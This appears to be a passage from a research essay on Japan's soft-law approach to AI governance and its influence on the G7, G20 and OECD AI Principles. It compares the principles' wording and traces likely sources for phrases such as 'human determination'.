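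Members also worried about the guidelines' growing length, and about local governments and small businesses that were only starting to manage AI. A second CSIS paper, *Norms in New Technological Domains*, treats this as a general weakness of soft law, saying that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies and that malicious people will not follow them. It adds that soft law can work in Japan because most businesses there accept and comply with such norms.

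Preferred Networks appears to have become one of them. In *AI Governance*, the company states that its framework is aligned with government guidelines. It also defended the guidelines against a proposed law in a presentation to the Cabinet Office on 10 September 2024. It argued that existing soft law was the right framework in principle, and that it would be hasty to legislate straight after issuing guidelines, before anyone had evaluated what companies were doing voluntarily. It warned that if Japan began with strict rules and relaxed them later, its companies would already have lost to foreign competitors.

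Hirano could take this as proof that guidelines need not harm developers. Wright could answer that a company may welcome voluntary guidelines because they help prevent legislation. Both points can be true, and the company's argument is consistent with both.

### The AI promotion act of 2025

Politicians had considered a stronger law. In February 2024, a project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. CSIS suggests that the team was less concerned with reducing risks in Japan than with avoiding criticism that the country's laws were inadequate if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world.

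The act that parliament passed on 28 May 2025 contains no new regulations or penalties. Its full title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI. It creates a strategic headquarters for AI within the government. It also provides for guidelines in line with international norms, the study of cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and guidance to businesses. CSIS doubted that the government had the staff to carry this out, because Japanese civil servants are in principle employed for life and few outside the two ministries know much about the technology.

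Critics who wanted binding rules object that eight years of soft law led to an act that still imposed no penalties. Defenders reply that Japan's binding rules are in other laws. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, a commentary from the National Bureau of Asian Research in the United States, argues that Japan combines general soft law with binding changes to the laws of particular sectors. For example, Japan reformed its safety rules for self-driving cars and, from 2020, allowed unmanned vehicles on public roads. The reform was binding, but it also gave developers a permission they had wanted.

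The government soon used the act to support more soft law. By January 2026 it had drafted a code on intellectual property and transparency for generative AI, in line with the act's purpose. Under the draft's "comply or explain" method, a company either follows each principle or gives its reasons for not doing so. This puts more pressure on companies than the 2017 guidelines, which developers could ignore without giving a reason.

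JANE, which had earlier questioned whether the state should guide developers, objected again in its comments of 26 January 2026. This time it asked the government to specify which article of the act the code was based on. It found the standard for an acceptable explanation unclear and requested a collection of good examples. It also wanted companies to be able to use their existing reports to investors instead of a new form.

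The people who had argued over the first guidelines were by then working on the successor guidelines. In the communications ministry's list of 7 August 2026, Hirano is chair of its AI governance panel. Kozuka and Ema are members, as are a representative of a national housewives' federation and managers from Google, Fujitsu and Rakuten.

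## From the Takamatsu meeting to the OECD Principles

The communications ministry wrote its 2017 guidelines for other governments as well as for Japanese developers. It had started looking for foreign support at the Takamatsu meeting in April 2016, and three years later 42 countries adopted principles written at the OECD. At most meetings in between, governments agreed only to keep discussing AI.

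### Takamatsu, April 2016

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, opened the Takamatsu meeting on 29 April 2016. It was the first meeting of the G7's ministers for information technology in about twenty years. She handed out the eight draft principles and proposed that the G7 lead an international discussion of guidelines for AI developers. After the first day, she told reporters that the other ministers had generally supported her call for further discussion, according to The Japan Times.

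A country could support that call without accepting any of the eight principles. At the closing press conference, a Japanese reporter asked Ed Vaizey, the British minister, about international rules for developing AI. Vaizey praised Japan's "very sensible approach" and said that Britain would like to help refine the principles, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016). Though friendly, he treated the principles as unfinished and had not raised them himself. Neither he nor the delegates from the European Union, Italy, the United States, Germany and Canada had mentioned AI in their opening remarks, which were mostly about internet access and the free flow of data.

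Takaichi gave the subject much more weight. She told the press conference that people expected AI to match human intelligence some day. She wanted the G7 to work with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to assess AI's effects and develop principles for it. Both organisations had sent observers. The OECD sent Andrew Wyckoff, its director for science, technology and innovation. His directorate included the digital economy division that later developed the OECD Principles.

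The ministers adopted three documents:

- The G7's *Charter for the Digitally Connected World* (2016) sets out long-term goals, such as protecting human rights online. It does not mention AI. The nearest passage is a promise to "facilitate R&D and adoption of emerging technologies".
- The joint declaration is a plan of action in four parts. By Takaichi's description, one part concerns innovation in new technologies, including AI. Dragus (2016), in *G7 ICT Ministers Make Advances in Kagawa*, counted 35 commitments in the declaration and listed the subjects they touched on, from gender to infrastructure and ageing populations, without mentioning AI.
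- An annex collects each country's own projects so that other members can join them. When Takaichi described what Japan would contribute to the shared work, she included the development of guidelines for AI research.

The eight principles do not appear in the charter, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications did not report in either of the other documents that the ministers had adopted them. In its official summary, *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), the ministry wrote "we agreed" about bringing 1.5 billion more people online and about opposing rules that force companies to store data locally, but it wrote "Japan proposed" about AI. The proposal was to study the social and economic effects of networked AI with international organisations, and to link the study to a discussion of "possible principles". If the other ministers had accepted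 the eight principles, the ministry would have had good reason to announce it.

Two years later, the ministry described the result more confidently. Tsuchiya told an international forum in March 2018 that the participating countries "agreed to [Takaichi's] proposal". Tsuchiya's slides show that she proposed that the G7 lead a discussion, and that the eight principles were a "tentative proposal" handed out beforehand. The two accounts are compatible if "agreed" refers only to the discussion and not to the principles.

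Tsuchiya's slides also describe the guidelines Takaichi had in mind as "non-regulatory and non-binding". Neither term is on the one-page handout from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In it, the ministry asked only for a framework that developers would take into account. The ministry may have intended soft law from the start, but it emphasized this later, during the argument with Japanese business.

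### The Tokyo forum and the draft of July 2017

The ministers at Takamatsu agreed that Japan would host a review seminar before the 2017 summit in Italy, as Dragus noted. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications held an international forum on AI at the University of Tokyo on 13 and 14 March 2017, and included it in its *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*. The forum's stated purpose was to advance discussion at the G7 and the OECD.

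The communications ministry invited people who could help it with the OECD and the G7. Its programme lists Anne Carblanc, head of the OECD's digital economy policy division, and Wonki Min, a South Korean deputy minister who chaired the OECD committee for that field. An adviser to Italy's economic development minister was to bring a message about the G7's plans, since Italy held the presidency that year. Edward Felten, a former White House deputy chief technology officer, was to give a keynote speech, and Google and Microsoft sent senior researchers or lawyers.

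The ministry also placed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on a panel with Carblanc, Felten and Osamu Sudo about the governance of AI networking. Tallinn had helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States, which study threats to humanity's survival. Japanese officials and OECD staff thus had direct contact with people who worried that AI could endanger humanity, two years before the OECD adopted its principles.

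According to a summary of the talks by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants generally wanted to reach consensus through continuing, open, worldwide discussion and to build a human-centred society in which many people shared the benefits of AI networking. The ministry's summary is weaker evidence of agreement than a joint statement would be.

On 30 May 2017, the Japanese Cabinet approved a national plan for information technology that covered discussion of these questions at the G7 and the OECD. This made it government policy to raise the subject abroad. Until then, one ministry and its advisers had done most of the work.

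The network society conference completed its draft guidelines for developers two months later, after the consultation in Japan. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications released them on 28 July as the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*. According to the OECD's entry on the guidelines, they were meant as a basis for talks at the G7 and the OECD. No foreign government had agreed to any of the draft's nine principles.

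### Turin, Paris and the Canadian presidency

The G7 ministers for information technology and industry met in Turin on 26 September 2017. In the one paragraph of their declaration devoted to AI, they shared a vision of "human-centric A.I." that would drive innovation and growth, but did not define the term (G7, 2017). An annex, *Multistakeholder Exchange on Human Centric AI for Our Societies* (G7, 2017), expands on the idea and refers to developing AI in harmony with their laws, policies and values.

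The annex contains the best evidence of what Takamatsu had achieved, and it carries more weight than Japan's own accounts because the other governments had accepted the wording. The ministers wrote that later events had built on "the debate initiated by" the Takamatsu meeting, and they named the Japanese ministry's guidelines as an example. But they credited the meeting only with starting a debate, and mentioned the guidelines only as one contribution to it.

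The annex also lists nine subjects of discussion. Five of them match principles on the Takamatsu handout: accountability, transparency, privacy, security and safety. The other four are economic growth, job creation, productivity and innovation. Human control of AI is not on the list, although controllability was one of the two principles that Japan's growth strategy had singled out in 2016. The ministers did not use the word "risk" in the annex or in the declaration's paragraph on AI. They wrote of "challenges", a milder word that suited a meeting about industry.

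Elsewhere in the declaration, they opposed general rules that would make companies hand over the source code of mass-market software before they could sell it in a country. Two months earlier, the network society conference had given a similar assurance that it did not expect developers to disclose their code. The declaration's position also limited what a G7 government could require in the name of transparency.

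The annex ends with the hope of further dialogue "supported by the OECD". This gave the OECD a reason to continue, though the ministers did not ask it to write principles.

A month later, on 26 and 27 October, the OECD held a conference in Paris with the communications ministry, titled "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". Makiko Yamada, a vice-minister at the ministry, recalled in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the transcript of a session in Berlin, that more than 300 experts and policymakers attended. In the same session, Karine Perset, who worked on AI policy at the OECD, said that its events on AI, which included the Paris conference and a 2016 foresight forum, had produced a fairly broad consensus that governments needed high-level principles.

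Perset was describing the success of her own organisation's events two years later, so her account is not independent evidence of a consensus. But it fits what happened next, as governments began work on principles seven months after the Paris conference.

Japan continued to present the issue in terms of risk. Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018) reports on an Internet Governance Forum session that reused the Paris conference's title. One speaker, Tominaga, recalled Japan's 2016 proposal and called for international discussion of risks such as a lack of transparency and loss of control. Both had been on the networking panel's list of ten types of risk. Tominaga said that Japan had "suggested" that the G7 take the lead, a weaker word than the "agreed" in Tsuchiya's slides.

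Canada took over the G7 presidency in 2018. In an annex on AI from that year, the G7 recalled the human-centric vision of Turin and focused on the economy. It expected AI to bring growth to countries with ageing populations and to help more people take part in work and society, if governments invested in education and skills. In June, the G7's leaders issued a common vision for AI at their summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, just over two years after Takaichi had raised the subject among ministers.

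### How the OECD's expert group worked

In May 2018, before the Charlevoix summit, the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, in which member governments are represented, agreed to form an expert group on AI, known as AIGO. The group was to work out the scope of principles that would encourage people to trust and adopt AI. The committee intended to turn the result into a draft recommendation during 2019, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

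National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most of the group's members, and the OECD invited some others. There are 55 members on the OECD's list of participants. Wonki Min, who had been on the programme of the Tokyo forum, chaired the group. He was now a vice-minister and still chaired the committee that had created the group, so he oversaw the work of both the experts and the governments.

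| Source of members | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 23 countries | 31 | Officials and academics, including two Japanese professors |
| European Commission | 2 | Policy staff |
| Business advisory committee | 4 | IBM, Microsoft |
| Trade union advisory committee | 2 | UNI Global Union |
| Civil society advisory council | 2 | Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Technical advisory committee | 1 | IEEE, an engineers' association |
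| Invited experts | 13 | OpenAI, DeepMind, Harvard, MIT, UNESCO |

Three of the 23 countries (Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were not OECD members. The invited experts included Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind's ethics group. Both laboratories were trying to build very capable AI.

Japan's two members were Sudo, who chaired the network society conference, and Susumu Hirano, who had led its work on the guidelines for developers. According to the OECD's profile of him, Sudo attended on behalf of Japan. Kentaro Kotsuki contributed without being a member. He headed the research department at the communications ministry's institute, and that department had served as the networking panel's secretariat.

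However, they had a small share of the seats. South Korea and the United States each had three members. AIGO also had subgroups on what AI is and on the life cycle of an AI system, and their four moderators came from Mexico, Slovenia, the United States and France. The list shows who had access to the discussion, but not who proposed a particular idea or how the group settled disagreements.

AIGO held four meetings in six months:

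1. Paris, 24 and 25 September 2018.
2. Paris, November 2018.
3. Cambridge, Massachusetts, January 2019, next to a conference on AI policy at MIT.
4. Dubai, February 2019, during the World Government Summit.

TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee, reported in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that members at the first meeting expected the principles to cover anything from protecting democratic values to the technical operation of AI systems and advice on government policy. TUAC arrived with its own list of priorities, first published in November 2017. It wanted people to remain in command of AI and to have a right to an explanation, insisted that nobody should ever "humanise" robots, and asked for money to help workers whose jobs changed. Some of these demands resemble the Japanese panels' concerns about control and dignity, but the unions made them from the point of view of employees.

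The OECD published AIGO's work in *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (2019). Besides the proposed principles, the group had produced a shared understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for its life cycle. In the final text, the life cycle has four phases: designing the system and preparing its data and models, verifying and validating it, deploying it, and operating and monitoring it.

Covering the whole life cycle of an AI system extended duties to more people. Takaichi's handout had dealt with the research and development of networked AI, and so with researchers and developers. A framework that continues through operation also covers a hospital or bank that runs a system somebody else built. According to the Internet Governance Forum transcript, Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, an AIGO member, told the Berlin session that the process was unusual because members had recognised that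 everyone with an active part in the life cycle, not just the technology provider, had a role in responsible AI. Microsoft, as a technology provider, had an interest in making this point, but it was also sensible, because many of the decisions that cause harm come after a system leaves its developer.

AIGO advised the governments but did not write the final text. Officials in the Committee on Digital Economy Policy drafted the recommendation from the group's last document and consulted other parts of the OECD. They approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, about a month after the experts finished in Dubai. The short interval suggests that the officials kept much of AIGO's document, although they could have changed any of it.

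### Adoption by the OECD and the G20

The OECD Council adopted the recommendation on 22 May 2019 at its ministerial meeting in Paris. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the signatories as the 36 member countries and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

With the OECD recommendation, governments agreed on principles for AI for the first time since the Takamatsu meeting. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for everyone involved with AI, which include values such as dignity and autonomy, and five recommendations for governments, which cover matters such as research funding and training. The Council also told the committee to write practical guidance and to report after five years on what countries had done. The OECD therefore had to continue working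 on AI, whereas the G7 ministers had let each new presidency decide whether to pursue the subject.

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019. The G20 includes the G7 countries and large economies such as China, India and Brazil, so Japan could use it to take the principles beyond the OECD's mostly wealthy members. Japan raised them in the G20's talks on the digital economy, and the leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles at their summit in Osaka in June, a month after the OECD's decision.

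Japan did not use its G20 presidency to revive the 2016 text or the 2017 draft. Yoichi Iida, the communications ministry official who had led the G20's discussions on AI, moderated the Berlin session that November. When Perset described the OECD and G20 principles as similar, Iida corrected her, saying that they were identical and that the G20 owed its achievement entirely to the OECD.

Six G20 countries had not adopted the OECD's recommendation: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Their leaders' welcome extended the reach of the principles, but it committed them to less than formal adoption would have, and the principles were not binding in either case. This left governments room to differ. The Chinese and American leaders both welcomed the G20's version in Osaka. Five months later, at the same session in Berlin, Robert Strayer, an American official, presented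 the OECD Principles as the shared values of democracies and contrasted them with China's use of facial recognition to pick out members of a minority, whom it then sent to camps.

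## How much of the OECD text came from Japan

Japan could have influenced the OECD Principles by persuading the OECD to take up AI, or by supplying ideas and wording for the text. Dates, funding and officials' recollections help to assess the first kind of influence. Assessing the second requires comparing the documents and checking where else the drafters could have found the same wording.

### Getting the OECD started

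In an interview on 28 March 2024 with Japan SPOTLIGHT, a Japanese policy magazine, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, Jerry Sheehan, said that the OECD's work on AI had begun in 2016 "with a good push from Japan", and that this let the OECD start developing the recommendation. His account is more credible than a Japanese official's would be, because he did not work for the Japanese government. But he had reason to be gracious, since he was speaking to a Japanese magazine five weeks before Japan chaired the ministerial meeting that revised the principles. He was also not yet director in 2016, when Andrew Wyckoff held the post.

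The OECD's slides from a 2019 conference, a less ceremonial source, support his account. The OECD used them to present its work on AI at AISIS in Mexico City that October. The slides list the G7 ministers' meeting in Japan in April 2016 first, ahead of any event the OECD held itself. The conference organisers repeated the list in *Outcomes of the Policy Session* (2019).

The OECD's formal history leaves Japan out. The background notes to the recommendation, in both the 2019 and current editions, date the start of the work to the OECD's Technology Foresight Forum on AI in November 2016, more than six months after the Takamatsu meeting. This is only weak evidence against Japanese influence, because an organisation writing its own history will tend to start with its own event.

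Wonki Min, the South Korean chair of the OECD's digital economy committee and later of its expert group, AIGO, also mentioned Japan's early interest. He moderated a session on AI at the Internet Governance Forum in December 2017. According to Digital Watch's report, Min said the communications ministry's support had made the session possible, and that the ministry had earlier expressed interest in an AI event in Paris in 2016, presumably the foresight forum. Min was thanking a co-organiser, but he had no national reason to exaggerate Japan's part.

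The ministry also contributed work and staff. It held the October 2017 Paris conference jointly with the OECD, as its notice of that month shows. One of its officials, Yuki Yokomori, was on secondment to the OECD when he co-proposed the December session, according to the forum's page for that session. Another, Nobuhisa Nishigata, worked at the OECD as an economist and policy analyst from 2017 to 2021. In *Greetings from Hosting Government*, he lists "the scoping process and the development of the OECD AI Principles" among his tasks there. All this began before May 2018, when governments agreed to work towards a recommendation.

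Japanese accounts of these years are consistent, but the people who wrote them had an interest in presenting Japan as influential. Nishigata, who returned to the ministry, credits Japan in his slides with having "initiated the G7 discussion on AI". *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) starts a timeline with the proposal at Takamatsu and continues to the OECD and the G20. Yoichi Iida was then both a senior ministry official and chair of the OECD committee. The Technology Governance Policy Research Unit's *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (2023), written by a University of Tokyo group, says the 2016 draft "catalyzed international attention" to the governance of AI. The paper addressed recommendations to a G7 summit that Japan was about to host.

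Others besides Japan have been credited with a part in the OECD's work on AI. The Blinken Open Society Archives' *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* credits Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, with having "helped launch" it, but doesn't explain how. The OECD would probably have taken up the subject within a year or two anyway. The White House, for instance, published its own report on the future of AI in October 2016.

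The first claim is nevertheless well supported. Japan raised the subject early, contributed staff and events to the discussion, and kept at it for two years. OECD officials voluntarily acknowledged this. Japan probably made the work happen sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

### The eight principles and the OECD's five

The second claim needs a closer look at what the OECD wrote. The OECD's recommendation of 2019 has five principles for everyone involved with AI:

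1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: people should use AI for beneficial ends, such as extending human abilities, reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
2. Human-centred values and fairness: those who build or run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and adopt safeguards to that end.
3. Transparency and explainability: they should give people enough information to know when they are dealing with AI, to understand a result and to challenge it if it harms them.
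4. Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. Those responsible should keep records that make decisions traceable, and manage risk throughout a system's life.
5. Accountability: they should answer for the proper working of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

The table compares these with the list that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications handed out at Takamatsu. "Carried over" means the OECD gave the idea its own principle with much the same meaning. "Reworded" means the idea has its own principle but the duty has changed. "Merged" means the idea became part of a wider principle.

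| Takamatsu, April 2016 | Nearest text in the OECD Principles, May 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency: people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | Principle 3: information for people who use AI or are affected by it | Reworded |
| User assistance: the system helps users and gives them chances to choose | None; principle 1 mentions "augmenting human capabilities" | Missing |
| Controllability: humans can control the system | Principle 2: "capacity for human determination", as an example of a safeguard | Merged |
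| Security: the system is robust and dependable | Principle 4: "robust, secure and safe" | Merged |
| Safety: no danger to life or body | Principle 4: no "unreasonable safety risk" | Merged |
| Privacy: no infringement of users' or others' privacy | Principle 2: "privacy and data protection" in a list of values | Merged |
| Ethics: respect for human dignity and individual autonomy | Principle 2: "freedom, dignity and autonomy" in the same list | Merged |
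| Accountability: developers answer to users and others with a stake | Principle 5 | Carried over |

Seven of Japan's eight principles thus have some counterpart in the OECD text. Japan was also in a position to influence that text, because Osamu Sudo and Susumu Hirano, who had led the work on the Japanese guidelines, sat on AIGO, and Nishigata was on the OECD's staff. These facts are the best argument for the second claim.

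Iida's slides for a study meeting in November 2025 go further than his earlier ones. Under the heading of Japan's contribution to international rules, he places three Japanese texts beside AIGO and labels them "input": the draft guidelines for developers of July 2017, the draft principles for users of August 2018, and the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* of March 2019. Sudo and Hirano could have brought the first two to AIGO's meetings. The finished *Social Principles* came too late, because Japan's government adopted them on 29 March 2019, two weeks after the OECD committee had approved its final draft. However, Sudo chaired the council that wrote them, so he may have passed on ideas from earlier drafts.

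The OECD Principles may even have influenced Japan's *Social Principles*. According to CSIS's paper on Japan's strategy, the Cabinet Office published the *Social Principles* to address pressing issues surrounding the OECD Principles.

The OECD text also contains a good deal that Japan's handout lacked, including fairness, the rule of law, labour rights and the whole of the first principle. Some of these ideas appeared elsewhere in the Japanese panels' work. The networking panel had wanted everyone to share in the benefits of AI, and the 2017 draft asked developers to prevent unfair discrimination. Labour rights have a more obvious source in the two trade union members of AIGO.

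Even the meaning of transparency changed. In 2016, the ministry wanted people to be able to explain and verify what a system does, which is mainly work for engineers and investigators. The OECD wanted people affected by a decision, such as a rejected borrower, to learn enough to contest it. A developer could meet the first aim with a full technical log that is of little use to the borrower, or the second with a short letter of explanation that wouldn't help an engineer find a fault.

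Similarity between texts is a poor guide to who influenced whom, as the OECD's own reporting shows. In its five-year review of the recommendation, the OECD (2024) names Japan's guidelines for developers among national guidelines that are "largely aligned" with the OECD Principles. It treats such guidelines as a sign of progress in carrying out the principles, even though the Japanese draft is nearly two years older than the principles.

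### Human control in the 2019 text

Controllability is a better test of Japan's influence on the OECD text than transparency or safety, because the Japanese panels gave it unusual prominence. They made it a separate principle, and Japan's growth strategy singled it out.

The OECD gave human control much less prominence. Under its second principle, those who build or run AI should adopt "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination", to protect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Human determination is only one example, and any safeguards have to suit the context and the state of the art. An official might, for instance, review a computer's decision to refuse a benefit.

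A right to have a person make the decision is different from the idea in the panel's scenarios, where somebody must be able to disconnect a robot whose firmware an attacker has taken over. Such a right does nothing to stop the robot. The 2019 text has no clause on stopping a system. The OECD mentions in its definition of an AI system's life cycle that somebody may decide to retire a system, but it attaches no duty to this. The requirement that systems be safe throughout their life arguably implies some means of stopping them.

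The phrase "human determination" also has a likelier source than Japan. On 23 October 2018, a coalition of civil society groups issued The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The second of its twelve items, "Right to Human Determination", would give everyone the right to a final decision made by a person. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), was a member of AIGO. EPIC (2018) reported in November that, at a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group in Paris, he had urged OECD countries to endorse the guidelines. AIGO was then midway through its work.

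The wording is unusual, the date fits, and an advocate of the phrase was present. The Japanese documents also have the advocates and the dates, but they use different words. EPIC later wrote in *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) that civil society groups had "played a key role" in developing the principles. EPIC has as much interest in that account as the ministry has in its own, but EPIC has better evidence on this phrase. The OECD still weakened the idea by turning an individual's right into one possible safeguard.

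### The revision of 2024

The OECD has changed the text twice. In November 2023, it revised the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition referred to "a given set of human-defined objectives", which matched Yutaka Matsuo's view that people supply the goals and machines supply the means. The new definition refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and no longer requires humans to define them.

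The OECD revised the principles more broadly on 3 May 2024. It added misinformation, environmental sustainability and responsible business conduct, and moved traceability and risk management from the fourth principle to the fifth. Privacy had been listed separately at Takamatsu, and the OECD made it a little more visible again by adding it to the heading of the second principle.

It also strengthened the wording on human control in two places. In the second principle, "capacity for human determination" became "capacity for human agency and oversight", which the OECD connected with the risk that people misuse a system or use it in ways its makers did not intend. Under a new clause in the fourth principle, there should be mechanisms, as appropriate, to ensure that AI systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if they "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired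 behaviour".

This clause is far closer to Japan's controllability principle than anything in the 2019 text. In 2016 and 2017, the panels had already discussed how to disconnect, stop and repair hijacked robots and faulty AI. The similar wording alone does not show that the OECD adopted the Japanese idea.

The OECD gave a different reason for the clause in its April 2024 report to the Council. It proposed the clause in light of discussions about humans losing control over AI, which it described as a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that Britain convened in November 2023. It expected the topic to come up again at the summits in Korea and France. It gave no Japanese source for the clause. The phrase "human agency and oversight" is word for word the first requirement in the ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in April 2019. CSIS's paper has a table comparing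 Europe with Japan. The European column includes agency and oversight, and the Japanese column includes preventing people from abusing machines and from depending on them.

Japan may still have had a part in the revision, as its officials were well placed by then. Iida chaired the parent committee by June 2024, and Nishigata has served as a vice-chair of its working party on AI. In its questions to governments about advanced AI, the OECD drew on a questionnaire for the Hiroshima process, which Japan had started. The report to the Council also cites the G7's priorities on generative AI as a reason for adding misinformation. Japan's 2023 G7 presidency therefore left a clearer trace in the revised text than its 2016 presidency, though on misinformation rather than control.

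The clause would allow another machine to override an AI system. The OECD explains in a background note that the aim is for systems to be overridden or repaired "by human interaction", but those words are not in the clause itself. The 2017 Japanese draft had openly allowed one AI to override another, provided that people could trust the supervising AI.

### Dignity, autonomy and networks

At first glance, dignity and autonomy seem to be Japan's clearest contribution. The Takamatsu handout pairs them, and so does the 2019 text in the phrase "freedom, dignity and autonomy". In 2024, the OECD changed "autonomy" to "autonomy of individuals", which is even closer to the Japanese wording. It probably did so to avoid confusion with the autonomy of machines, which the same document also mentions.

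Human dignity and autonomy were commonly paired in Europe before AIGO met. In March 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, listed dignity first and autonomy second among its principles for AI. Japan's networking panel had also cited a European project, RoboLaw, when it wrote about the two values. So even if the OECD took the phrase from Japan, it may have originated in Europe.

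The OECD also left out the Japanese panels' specific concerns about dignity and autonomy, which were that a machine could steer its owner's decisions and that people could be nudged without noticing. In 2019, the OECD listed dignity and autonomy among more than ten values and did not mention manipulation. It did not use "ethics" as a heading either. Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, who later joined AIGO, had argued at the December 2017 session that ethics depend too much on the society that defines them, and that principles such as trust, justice, security and privacy were a better basis. The OECD's list fits that preference, although many other people shared it.

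The OECD text leaves out AI networking, the panels' central idea. The Takamatsu handout refers to the "AI network system" in nearly every principle. The OECD defines an AI system as a single machine-based system that affects its surroundings, and none of its principles covers what happens when several systems with different owners interact. The nearest passages recommend that governments encourage interoperability and support global technical standards. These resemble the principle of collaboration that the Japanese conference added in 2017, but they deal with making connections easier and omit the danger that connections bring. In 2024, the OECD also began to use "interoperable" to describe the policies of different countries, a use unrelated to machines exchanging messages.

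This absence is the strongest evidence against the second claim. If Japan had shaped the text deeply, the text would probably contain some trace of the idea that set Japan's panels apart. Sudo and Hirano may have argued for that idea and lost, or decided it was too unfamiliar to push for. Either way, the ideas in the final text were ones that Japan shared with nearly everyone else.

### Other sources for the same words

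The oldest alternative source for the OECD text is the OECD's own earlier work. Accountability, the one Takamatsu principle that the OECD carried over intact, had originally come from the OECD. The ministry's 2016 proposal took OECD guidelines on privacy and security as its starting point, and the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines already had an accountability principle. Under it, whoever controls personal data should be accountable for measures that give effect to "the principles stated above". In 2019, the OECD similarly made AI actors accountable for "the respect of the above principles".

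The wording on risk management has a similar history. Under the fourth principle of 2019, AI actors should manage risk "based on their roles, the context, and their ability to act". The OECD's 2015 recommendation on digital security risk contains the same phrase, apart from a comma. The 2019 preamble cites both that recommendation and the privacy guidelines. The drafters evidently reused standard OECD language, as officials usually do when governments have already agreed to it.

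Among outside sources, the European Commission's expert group is Japan's most serious rival for influence on the OECD text. It published a first draft of its ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018, between AIGO's second and third meetings, and two Commission officials were members of AIGO. The draft's requirements included human oversight, respect for human autonomy, non-discrimination, privacy, robustness, safety, transparency and accountability. These cover more of the OECD's second and fourth principles than the Takamatsu handout does. The draft was organised around "Trustworthy AI", and the OECD's principles are for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The Japanese handout doesn't contain the word "trustworthy". However, the OECD committee had asked for principles to "foster trust in and adoption of AI" in May 2018, seven months before the European draft, so the OECD's emphasis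 on trust did not come entirely from that draft.

The Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in January 2017 after a conference in California, include human control, human dignity and a requirement that AI systems be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". The OECD's phrase is "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was on a panel with the OECD's Anne Carblanc at the ministry's Tokyo forum in March 2017. If anything from Asilomar reached the OECD that way, Japan's contribution was to bring the two of them together.

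Engineers had their own route to the OECD through their professional association, the IEEE, which put human well-being in the subtitle of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its December 2016 statement on AI ethics. Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the IEEE's standards association, spoke on transparency, oversight and ethics at the October 2017 Paris conference, according to CSISAC (2017), the civil society council that advises the OECD. He then joined AIGO. The OECD's first principle ends with well-being, but the OECD had been measuring well-being for years, and the networking panel had considered the OECD's well-being index in 2016.

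The term "human-centric" comes from the G7's statements. Ministers endorsed a vision of human-centric AI in Turin in 2017, and Iida's 2024 timeline attributes that vision to the meeting. At the Paris conference a month later, participants wanted safeguards to keep AI human-centric, according to the OECD's summary. They were also concerned about transparency, oversight, discrimination, privacy, security and safety. Most of the vocabulary of the 2019 Principles was therefore in use at the OECD almost a year before AIGO first met. Japan co-hosted the conference, but more than 40 people spoke at it, so co-hosting alone does not show that the vocabulary came from Japan.

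### What would settle the question

A shared word is evidence of influence only if it would be unlikely to appear in both texts otherwise. If nine out of ten statements on AI from these years included transparency, for example, two of them would very probably share it even if neither had influenced the other. A rare phrase is stronger evidence, so "human determination" supports EPIC's influence on the OECD text, while the lack of anything like "AI networking" counts against Japan's.

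A comparison of wording can also miss real influence. A delegate may persuade a committee to drop a bad clause, and the final text will not show it. Japan wanted non-binding principles and got them, but this does not show that Japan influenced the text, because no OECD recommendation is binding. Japan may also have affected what the drafters thought a list of AI principles should look like, by circulating one first. This is plausible but nearly impossible to detect in the finished text.

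The records that could decide the matter are those of the drafting:

- AIGO's minutes and the successive versions of its proposals, which would show when "human determination" and "dignity and autonomy" came in, and who asked for them.
- The written comments that governments sent to the digital economy committee. If Japan had asked for a separate principle of control, the request should be there.
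- A comparison of AIGO's last document with the draft that the committee approved on 15 March 2019, to separate the experts' choices from the governments'.
- Interviews with people who saw more than one stage.

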